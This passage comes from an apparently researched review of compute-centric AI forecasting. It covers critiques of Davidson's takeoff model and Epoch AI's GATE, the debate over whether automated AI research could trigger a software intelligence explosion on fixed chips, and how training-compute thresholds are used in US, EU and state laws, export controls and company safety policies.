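The same critic challenged the claim that a slower takeoff means earlier AGI. The claim holds when only the gap changes, but whatever widens the gap may also have other effects. For example, if businesses and laboratories find AI hard to fit into their work, the later tasks take longer to automate and AI helps less with research. When the critic widened the gap, made ρ more negative and removed AI's option of thinking for longer, takeoff became slower and AGI arrived later.

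Other readers objected that semi-endogenous growth theory has little empirical support. Davidson answered that he knew of no better way to forecast how investment turns into technical progress. The theory fits the long slowdown in returns to research, but his estimate for software relies on two questionable inputs. He calls the figure for research spending shaky, and later measurements suggest that the doubling time of 2.5 years is too long. He estimates that assuming faster software progress would move the forecast for AGI two to five years earlier and make the predicted takeoff faster.

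### GATE and the wider economy

Davidson assumes how investment changes before and after the wake-up, without asking whether anyone would profit from the spending. He describes these assumptions as "hacky". Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) introduces a successor, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which calculates investment instead of assuming it.

In GATE, an imaginary planner divides the world's output each year between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The planner chooses the division that gives people the most valuable consumption over time. More effective compute lets AI do more kinds of task, and chips that aren't training new models run "digital workers" on those tasks. With the default settings, output is:

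Output = constant × (combined work of people and AI)^0.65 × (ordinary capital)^0.35

GATE calculates the combined work with a task-based function like Davidson's, with ρ set to −0.65. The cost of adding chips rises steeply if the planner tries to build them faster than factories can grow. Better hardware improves only new chips, whereas better software improves every chip already in use. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, praised this distinction and the way the model brings AI engineering into growth economics.

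The model isn't independent evidence for the compute-centric framing. Its default training requirement, 10^36.5 FLOP, comes from Cotra's report, and its estimate of the returns to hardware research comes from another of Davidson's reports. Like the models in those reports, it leaves out data and treats every improvement in method as an increase in effective compute.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the model's planner would invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. Growth in the model can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, but exceeding 30% a year usually requires automating 50% to 70%.

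The production function limits such a surge. With ρ at −0.65, even unlimited AI labour on 30% of tasks raises output only about 1.8-fold unless capital grows or AI takes over more tasks. At 20% annual growth, output would reach that limit in a little over three years. The fast growth in GATE therefore depends on automation continuing to advance.

Epoch AI built three optional features to make the results less extreme. The first limits investors to part of the benefit of their research, the second makes them unsure how many tasks AI will ever be able to do, and the third prevents workers from changing tasks. With all three switched on, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. With the first two, the planner's initial investment falls from 24% of world output to 15%.

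Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they admit that they can't identify why their figures are so far from actual spending. But the default planner is assumed to be certain that enough compute will automate everything, and people earn about $50 trillion a year for work that AI could then do. These assumptions lead almost directly to enormous investment. Even the uncertain planner gives a 50% chance that full automation is possible. The result is therefore better evidence of what investors would do if they believed the compute-centric framing than of whether the framing is right.

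Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reviewed GATE and found its default inputs very different from the values he thought likely. He also found its controls less intuitive than those of Davidson's model. Epoch AI advises users to treat GATE's results as a description of how the model's parts interact, and wrote in its 2025 impact report that the model still needs to be calibrated against real data.

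Potlogea and Ho note opposing criticisms of GATE. Sceptics say that it ignores how slowly businesses adopt technology and that AI would need robots to do physical work. Some AI researchers consider it too cautious, because AI in the model doesn't speed up research outside chips and software. GATE also can't represent AI that rapidly improves its own software while the rest of the economy barely changes, because in the model, software gains of several orders of magnitude in a year would require the whole economy to grow by more than 1,000% a year.

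## Whether software progress can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips

In Davidson's model and in GATE, AI speeds up progress partly by attracting more money for chips. A narrower question is whether AI that does AI research could keep accelerating algorithmic progress with no new hardware. Researchers call such an acceleration a software intelligence explosion. It could happen quickly because a company can run better software on the chips it already has, without waiting years for new chip factories and power stations to be built.

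### The threshold at one

The answer depends on r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But ideas also get harder to find, so the next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one. Dividing the extra work among twice as many researchers gives:

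Length of next doubling = length of last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = length of last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is exactly 1, the work and the workforce grow at the same rate and every doubling takes equally long. If the first doubling takes 4 months, other values of r give:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
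| 0.8 | 19% longer | 19 months | 98 months |
| 1 | The same | 4 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 1.4 months | 25 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 5 days | 13 months |

At r = 1.2, the doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them would take only about 37 months. Efficiency would then be infinite, which is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point, and nobody knows how far efficiency would have risen by then. The calculation also assumes that AI labour is the only input to research, and that the compute needed to run AI researchers falls as fast as the compute needed to train models.

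The threshold determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but slowing progress can still be fast. At r = 0.8, efficiency would rise more than fivefold in the first year.

### Estimating r from the past

Nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research, so estimates of r come from periods when people did the research. If research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort, both in natural logarithms. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), put growth in efficiency at 1.1 a year, or about 3-fold, and growth in OpenAI's staff at 0.85, or about 2.3-fold. These figures give an r of about 1.3, close to the 1.25 in Davidson's 2023 model.

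Tadepalli collects other estimates. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho studied computer chess in 2024, where software has a long record. The research organisation Forethought published two reports in 2025. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compared efficiency doubling times in several domains with the growth of research inputs. Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* relied on evidence from computer vision.

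| Estimate | Domain | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | No single value | 1 to 4 |

Most of these ranges include 1, and both numbers in the division are uncertain. Ho now thinks that efficiency grows about 10-fold a year rather than 3-fold, and wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that this should raise estimates of r several-fold. But if nothing else changes, r only roughly doubles, from 1.3 to 2.7, because it depends on the logarithm of growth. Growth of 1.5-fold a year would give an r of only 0.5. Ho also isn't sure that progress was this fast before the recent rise in post-training, so the new rate may not be valid to combine with staff figures from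 earlier years.

The rate of staff growth depends on whose staff are counted. OpenAI has more than doubled its staff each year, but Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23% a year. If progress depends on the whole sector's work, a threefold annual growth in efficiency implies an r above 5.

### Experiments need chips

Even a correct estimate of r for human researchers might not apply to AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tom Cunningham, Lukas Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates several possible bottlenecks, including human labour, data, and the compute for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers. Most of the debate has been about compute for experiments. If testing an idea takes a thousand chips for a week, more ideas don't help a laboratory whose chips are all in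 use.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how much this matters. Their key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute in research:

- If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for missing compute, and the threshold for r stays at 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, growth in labour counts only in proportion to labour's share of research. If compute makes up two-thirds of research spending, r has to exceed 3.
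- If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on research, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find, in which case a constant number of human researchers would also have been enough. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

The middle case lowers the estimate of r considerably. Ho and Whitfill put growth in compute spending at 1.3 log units a year. If compute has two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third, research inputs grow by about 1.15 a year, so r is 1.1 ÷ 1.15, or about 0.96. With chips fixed, only the staff input can grow, and its one-third weight reduces the effective return to about 0.3.

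Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. When labour became 1% more expensive relative to compute, the ratio of research compute to staff rose by about 2.6%. The resulting σ of 2.58 means that labour and compute can easily replace each other.

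They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers would not speed up progress without also adding large experiments.

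The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Direct figures for research compute weren't available, so the paper assumes that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and the paper warns that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which implies a very different ratio. Assuming the wrong ratio would change the estimate of σ if the true ratio changed over the years, but not if it stayed constant.

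A limit on the speed-up can also be high enough to allow a large acceleration first. Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses the same kind of production function as his takeoff model, with labour and compute as inputs and ρ at −0.2. Unlimited AI labour would then speed up software progress about 30-fold. If the inputs have equal weight, the limit is 2^(−1/ρ), which is 32 at a ρ of −0.2 but only 4 at the −0.5 in his 2023 model and about 3 at GATE's −0.65. At 30 times the present speed, a year's progress would take 12 days, at least until ideas became harder to find. Epoch AI raised the same objection about complementary inputs but said it knew of no good estimate of how strongly they complement each other.

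People who doubt the bottleneck point out that compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude without either compute or researchers becoming a hard limit. This is good evidence against a low ceiling if the relevant input is total compute. It is weaker evidence if the relevant input is near-frontier experiments, since those have grown in size too.

AI researchers might also need fewer large experiments. They could design each one more carefully, or predict full-scale results from runs a thousandth of the size. Whitfill and Wu's second version allows for such predictions but holds their quality constant. If AI kept getting better at them, each chip would support more useful experiments. But many innovations that look good at small scale fail at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 and whom Ho quotes in Epoch AI's newsletter. Others work only at large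 scale. Ho thinks that training on human feedback and reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

### Gains that come from larger training runs

A fixed stock of chips limits the training run as well as the experiments before it. If much of the measured efficiency gain came from using a few inventions, such as the transformer, at ever larger scales, it depended partly on having more chips. Ho argued in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026 that existing models of a software explosion attribute these gains to research effort and therefore overstate r. If larger runs accounted for half of the 3-fold annual gain, measured in logarithms, an r of 1.3 would fall to about 0.65.

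A laboratory with fixed compute could still discover something as good as the transformer, but it would get the benefit only once, at the size of its current training runs.

Ho describes several ways around the limit. AI systems doing research might find one invention with a large effect at current scales, or many with small effects. He thinks both are probably hard, since people would otherwise have found them already, though AI systems far more able than human researchers might succeed. Better data could be an easier route. Capabilities improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent inventions do. An explosion might then come from AI building better practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Nobody knows how far that can go, and the value of better data may also depend on scale.

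After reviewing this evidence, Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, though he doesn't rule it out. He puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year at about 15%.

### Dividing the work

Research may also be hard to split among a suddenly enormous workforce. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, starts by comparing research with ordinary production. A company that doubles its factories, workers and materials can at least double its output, but two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery, because anyone can already use the first team's result.

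In the growth equation behind GATE, r is λ ÷ φ, and λ is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. Estimates of r therefore reflect the λ of laboratories that roughly doubled their staff each year. If the workforce grew a hundredfold in a year, researchers might duplicate more work and might wait more often for one another's results. If that lowered λ by a fifth, an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.96.

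Trammell thinks that methods for dividing and recombining research have usually improved fast enough that a shortage of inputs limited progress more than poor coordination did. These methods can keep improving. Systems that coordinate teams of AI agents are an early example, and AI researchers could work on better ones. The past may be a poor guide to how well coordination would keep up with research inputs that grow extremely fast, but his argument is mainly about delay and gives no reason to think that coordination has a permanent limit.

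### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli objects to the usual model for a different reason. The model measures research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Taken literally, this means that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore treats AI research as many different tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks, so doing the same task better also counts as a gain in efficiency.

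Neither is enough alone. If efficiency improves but capability doesn't, the tasks that still need people hold everything back. Even unlimited AI labour can raise research output only to:

Ceiling = output of people alone ÷ (1 − share of tasks AI can do)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, taken from GATE, the exponent is about 2.6. Automating half the tasks puts the ceiling at 6 times human output, and automating 90% raises it to about 370 times.

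If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and research output can't exceed the human workforce plus the number of equivalent AI researchers those chips can run. Progress can keep accelerating only if efficiency and the ceiling that capability sets each double more than once for every doubling of cumulative research (returns above 1).

Tadepalli's efficiency estimate divides annual growth in efficiency by annual growth in research labour. He averages four measurements of efficiency growth, giving half the weight to efficiency gains in running models, which determine how many AI researchers the chips can run, and dividing the rest equally among three measurements of training efficiency. The average is 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, or 2.5-fold growth. Dividing this by 0.86 for research labour gives 1.07.

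One of those three counts only the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments that don't depend on scale, which come to just 0.09 a year. Leaving that one out and keeping the other weights in proportion would raise the return from 1.07 to 1.26. Counting experimental compute as a research input, as Ho and Whitfill do, would lower the return to 0.8.

Measuring capability takes more steps, because no public list shows all AI research tasks and which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. He then estimates how people's working time divides between short and long tasks, and concludes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Software progress alone would therefore shrink the share of work that only people can do at 3.45 times the rate needed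 for acceleration.

This figure depends heavily on 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour gives a return of about 1.4. None of the tasks with a measured time took more than 18.5 hours, so the curve for longer research projects is an extrapolation.

To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew each input at random from its plausible range 200,000 times:

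| Condition | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | 1.07 (the lower of the two) | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Progress accelerates without new chips in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli says this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, because its returns are lower in 80% of the draws.

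The rate of efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty. Learning it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an explosion, while learning all the other inputs would remove 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

A return slightly above 1 would make progress accelerate gradually. In the simple model, if the first doubling takes 4 months, a return of 1.07 makes each doubling about 4% shorter than the last, so a thousandfold gain takes 33 months instead of the 40 it would take at a constant pace.

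Tadepalli's model leaves out two of the most disputed parts of the question. It includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of chips for experiments can't slow progress in the model. It also assumes that some research tasks always need people, although he acknowledges that some experts expect AI to take over nearly all of this research within a few years. If AI could do every task, the human ceiling would disappear, and so would the capability condition, but the efficiency condition would remain.

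### What companies report about automated research

Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 that AI was speeding up their own research. But Tadepalli points out that each developer publishes different statistics, and that these may not be the ones that matter most for forecasting an explosion. Anthropic, for example, divided its model development work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI had automated it. It published only the overall shares, so Tadepalli couldn't use the list in his estimate.

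Figures on how much research AI can do are mainly evidence about capability, which already looks like the easier of his two conditions to meet. Automating a larger share of research raises the maximum possible output, but how close a company gets to that maximum depends on efficiency.

To estimate r, a company would also need to know how much its total research effort, human and AI, had grown, and how much that growth had improved efficiency, apart from the effects of its growing stock of chips. r could be 0.8 or 1.2 even with a high automated share, because each new idea could save less compute than the last even if AI did nearly every task.

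Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that would give more direct evidence, such as randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers. If teams with half the compute made nearly as much progress by planning their experiments more carefully, that would be evidence that labour can replace chips. A laboratory could run such a trial now, without waiting for AI to automate the rest of its research.

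## Compute in law, export controls and company safety policies

Forecasters count training compute to estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability. Since 2023, legislators have used the same count to decide which models a law should cover, and AI companies have used effective compute to decide when to repeat safety tests. Both uses rely on a relationship between compute and ability that changes whenever developers find better methods.

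### Why compute became a point of control

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the fullest argument for governing AI through its hardware. A developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy a dataset, a research paper or a trained model at almost no cost, which makes all three hard to restrict. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, and four properties make them easier to control:

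- Large clusters are detectable. One with 20,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, and only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023.
- Chips are excludable. Whoever holds a chip can cut off a user, and a chip that is working for one customer can't work for another at the same time.
- Compute is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one is.
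- The supply chain is concentrated. A handful of companies dominate chip design, chip manufacture and the lithography machines that print the circuits.

Sastry and colleagues list measures that these properties would allow, including an international chip registry, compulsory reports from cloud companies about large training runs, and physical limits on how many chips an owner can network together. They disagree about which of these would be desirable. They also warn that algorithmic progress and narrow models that are dangerous despite using little compute could weaken the approach.

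In 2018, OpenAI chose to track compute because it was easy to count. Ease of counting is a weak reason for a forecaster to use a measure, since the measure can still produce a forecast with the wrong date. It is a better reason for a regulator, who needs a rule that a company can check before it starts training and that an outsider can verify afterwards.

### What connects the forecasts to the laws

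The best-documented link is Lennart Heim. He helped to found Epoch in 2022, then worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, an Oxford research organisation that Open Philanthropy also funded. While there, he was a main author on the paper with Sastry. He later wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the main academic defence of compute thresholds in law.

The papers by Sastry and colleagues and by Heim and Koessler both take their figures for the growth of training compute from Epoch. Sastry and colleagues also cite Sutton's bitter lesson as evidence that compute matters, while Heim and Koessler rely on work by Davidson and others for how much post-training can add to a model. Sastry, who was at OpenAI in 2024, later joined Davidson and Anson Ho in the writing group for the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues.

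These links connect the forecasters to the researchers who argued for thresholds, but not to the numbers in the laws. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) points out that none of the policies justifies choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP over some other number. The numbers don't come from Cotra's anchors, whose medians run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Officials may have chosen them by looking at the models of the day. In mid-2024, estimates put GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra just above 10²⁵ FLOP, and no developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶.

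US officials have given national security and military competition as reasons for the chip export rules. No known citation or grant connects those rules to Cotra's or Davidson's forecasts.

### The legal thresholds

| Rule | Models it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
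| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, for the "systemic risk" duties | In force |
| California SB 1047 | Above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ operations | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

President Biden's order of October 2023 required any company planning a training run above a compute threshold to notify the government, describe how it protected the trained model from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The general threshold was meant for future models, but an existing protein model, xTrimoPGLM, already exceeded the separate threshold for biological models about sixfold. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

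EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. The provider can try to show that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users and the quality of the training data, and it can change the threshold itself. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

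The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain how to count training compute. A provider may estimate it from parameters and tokens or from chips and running time, as long as it believes the estimate is within 30% of the true figure. For Llama 3.1 405B, the two methods differ by almost a fifth, so either would be accurate enough. The count includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate synthetic data. A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

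California's first attempt, SB 1047, would also have required data centres to verify the identity of any customer who used enough compute to train a covered model, according to Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill partly because of its threshold. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

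A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ threshold but requires much less of developers. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of frontier models. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's SB 53, but amendments brought the two laws close together. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The original covered models that exceeded both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also covered some models distilled from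 them, but the final definition doesn't mention distillation. The test for a large developer was based on compute and now uses California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes clear, as older rules did not, that the compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The count therefore covers reasoning training but not the compute a finished model uses to reason when it answers.

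Every developer of a covered model must publish a short report when it releases the model. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The deadline for reporting safety incidents is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

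Congress could override both state laws. A House draft from June would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also set aside state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that, even without a statutory threshold, courts and regulators applying existing law might treat training compute as a sign of how risky a system is.

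### Chip export rules

Export controls restrict the supply of compute directly. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. Under the 2023 rules, a chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and the main limit is 4,800. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, more than three times the limit. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case for some chips above that limit.

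The AI Diffusion Framework, a US rule issued in January 2025, would have controlled the export of some models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

Controls on chip sales left a gap because Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026), describes a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Under the four-property argument, the owner of a chip can always exclude a user, and the new rule is an attempt to make owners outside the United States do so.

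Efficiency gains affect export controls differently from legal thresholds. If one country's developers have a tenth of another's compute and both sides improve their methods threefold a year, the controls still preserve the leader's tenfold advantage. But the country with less compute reaches any given level of ability about two years after the leader, or one year after if methods improve tenfold a year. Export controls can therefore delay a dangerous capability but can't permanently prevent it.

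### Effective compute in company policies

AI companies have adopted effective compute, the framing's central quantity, more directly than any government has. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, as well as every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, required tests after every twofold increase. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed to test after every sixfold increase. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, these increases take about seven, four and nine months.

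A company can estimate effective compute from its own experiments. Heim and Koessler thought this made it suitable for internal policies but advised regulators against using it. Researchers haven't agreed which measure of performance to base it on, or when during training to measure it. A regulator would need access to trade secrets to check the figure, and publishing it could reveal how far a company's algorithms had advanced.

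Effective compute can be a poor guide to whether a model needs testing, depending on how it is measured. A company that calculated it from pre-training loss would have seen almost no difference between GPT-4o and o3, although o3 was far more capable. If the company used benchmark scores instead, it would have to test the model before it could decide whether testing was needed.

Later policies rely less on a compute trigger. Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the fourfold figure but applied it to domains relevant to serious risks, and added a second trigger for six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Its February 2026 version relies mainly on risk reports due every three to six months. OpenAI's April 2025 revision dropped the twofold trigger and covers every frontier model the company plans to release, along with smaller updates that prove unexpectedly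 capable.

According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and most of their commitments were voluntary. New York's law will make some of these commitments compulsory. A large developer will have to explain how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and it can face a penalty for breaking its own framework. Under the law, FLOP determines which models need a framework, and the developer defines which capabilities count as dangerous.

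### How efficiency gains wear away a threshold

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes algorithmic efficiency as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based governance. The arithmetic is simple. Take an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training today, exactly the US states' threshold, and assume that better methods keep reducing the compute it needs:

| Years from now | FLOP needed, 3× gain a year | FLOP needed, 10× gain a year | Largest training run, growing 5× a year |
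|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 6 × 10²⁸ |
| 5 | 4 × 10²³ | 10²¹ | 1.6 × 10³⁰ |

At 40% utilisation, a developer would need about 97,000 H100s to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. Five years later, it could train a model of the same ability in a month with 400 of those chips at the slower rate of progress, or with one at the faster rate. The compute needed for that ability would fall below even the EU's threshold within about two years at the slower rate and one year at the faster rate.

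The last row is uncertain, partly because the rates come from studies of how fast developers catch up with existing models, and those studies disagree widely. Gundlach and colleagues also found that some savings shrink in smaller runs. If other improvements behave the same way, the compute needed for an ability will take longer to fall from today's 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²¹ than a constant tenfold rate implies. Distillation from a model that already has the ability would shorten that time.

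SB 53's coverage may already have eroded somewhat. Sam McCandlish says most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If he counts compute as SB 53 does, those models fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model, and Anthropic isn't required to publish a transparency report under the law when it releases them. They could still exceed the EU's threshold.

A fixed threshold also has the opposite fault of covering more and more models that are no longer remarkable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 will have exceeded 10²⁶. Cheaper chips add to the number. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $70 million if an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour. If compute per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2023, the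 same run will cost less than $10 million five years later.

Legislators face a trade-off in setting a compute threshold. Lowering it would keep covering models with a given ability as they come to need less compute, but would also bring start-ups and universities under the rules. Raising it would exempt those smaller developers, but would also leave more capable models unregulated.

### What training compute leaves out

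Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, wrote the most detailed critique of compute thresholds, arguing that they are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* is a shorter version for policymakers. Cohere develops models, so it has a commercial interest in how governments regulate them, but most of Hooker's points are easy to check.

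Her first evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best average score for a model with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

The second comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the laws count compute rather than parameters. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens, Llama 3 8B took 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon took 3.8 × 10²⁴, about five times as much. Llama 3 8B is still the better model despite using less compute, so Hooker's point holds, but the two models differ much less in training compute than in parameters.

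She also identifies gaps in the early rules. They didn't specify whether the developer of a mixture-of-experts model should count every expert or only those that process a given token, or whether to add up the compute of several modest models that work together as one product. A developer could avoid the US order's lower threshold for biological models by keeping biological sequences below half of its training data. Two models with equal training compute also count as equally risky, even if only one has had safety training. New York's definition and the EU guidelines have since settled some of the counting questions, but no method of counting FLOP could reflect the effect of safety training.

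Her strongest objection is that models can become more capable after training. Citing Davidson and others, she says that techniques such as letting a model reason step by step, or choosing the best of several answers, can improve performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. Giving a model a search tool or a very long document also adds ability, with little or no extra training compute.

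Reasoning models have made this objection much more important. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and adds 20% for reasoning training. Under New York's definition, the total is 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the threshold. If reasoning is worth a tenfold increase in training compute, as Epoch AI estimated for some tests, the model performs like one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP without reasoning, and the law would cover that model.

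*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that inference scaling could make training-compute thresholds unworkable. Adding inference to the count wouldn't easily fix this, because the total would then depend on how someone uses a model as well as on how its developer trained it. The same trained model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. The problem is limited because returns to extra inference level off. A GPT-4-level model run with 100,000 times the usual compute probably couldn't make good use of most of it.

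### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of these facts. Training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They think Hooker misjudges the purpose of the thresholds. In their view, a threshold should pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, and capability tests should then determine what safeguards each one needs. They also think most AI law, including rules on discrimination, privacy and copyright, shouldn't depend on compute.

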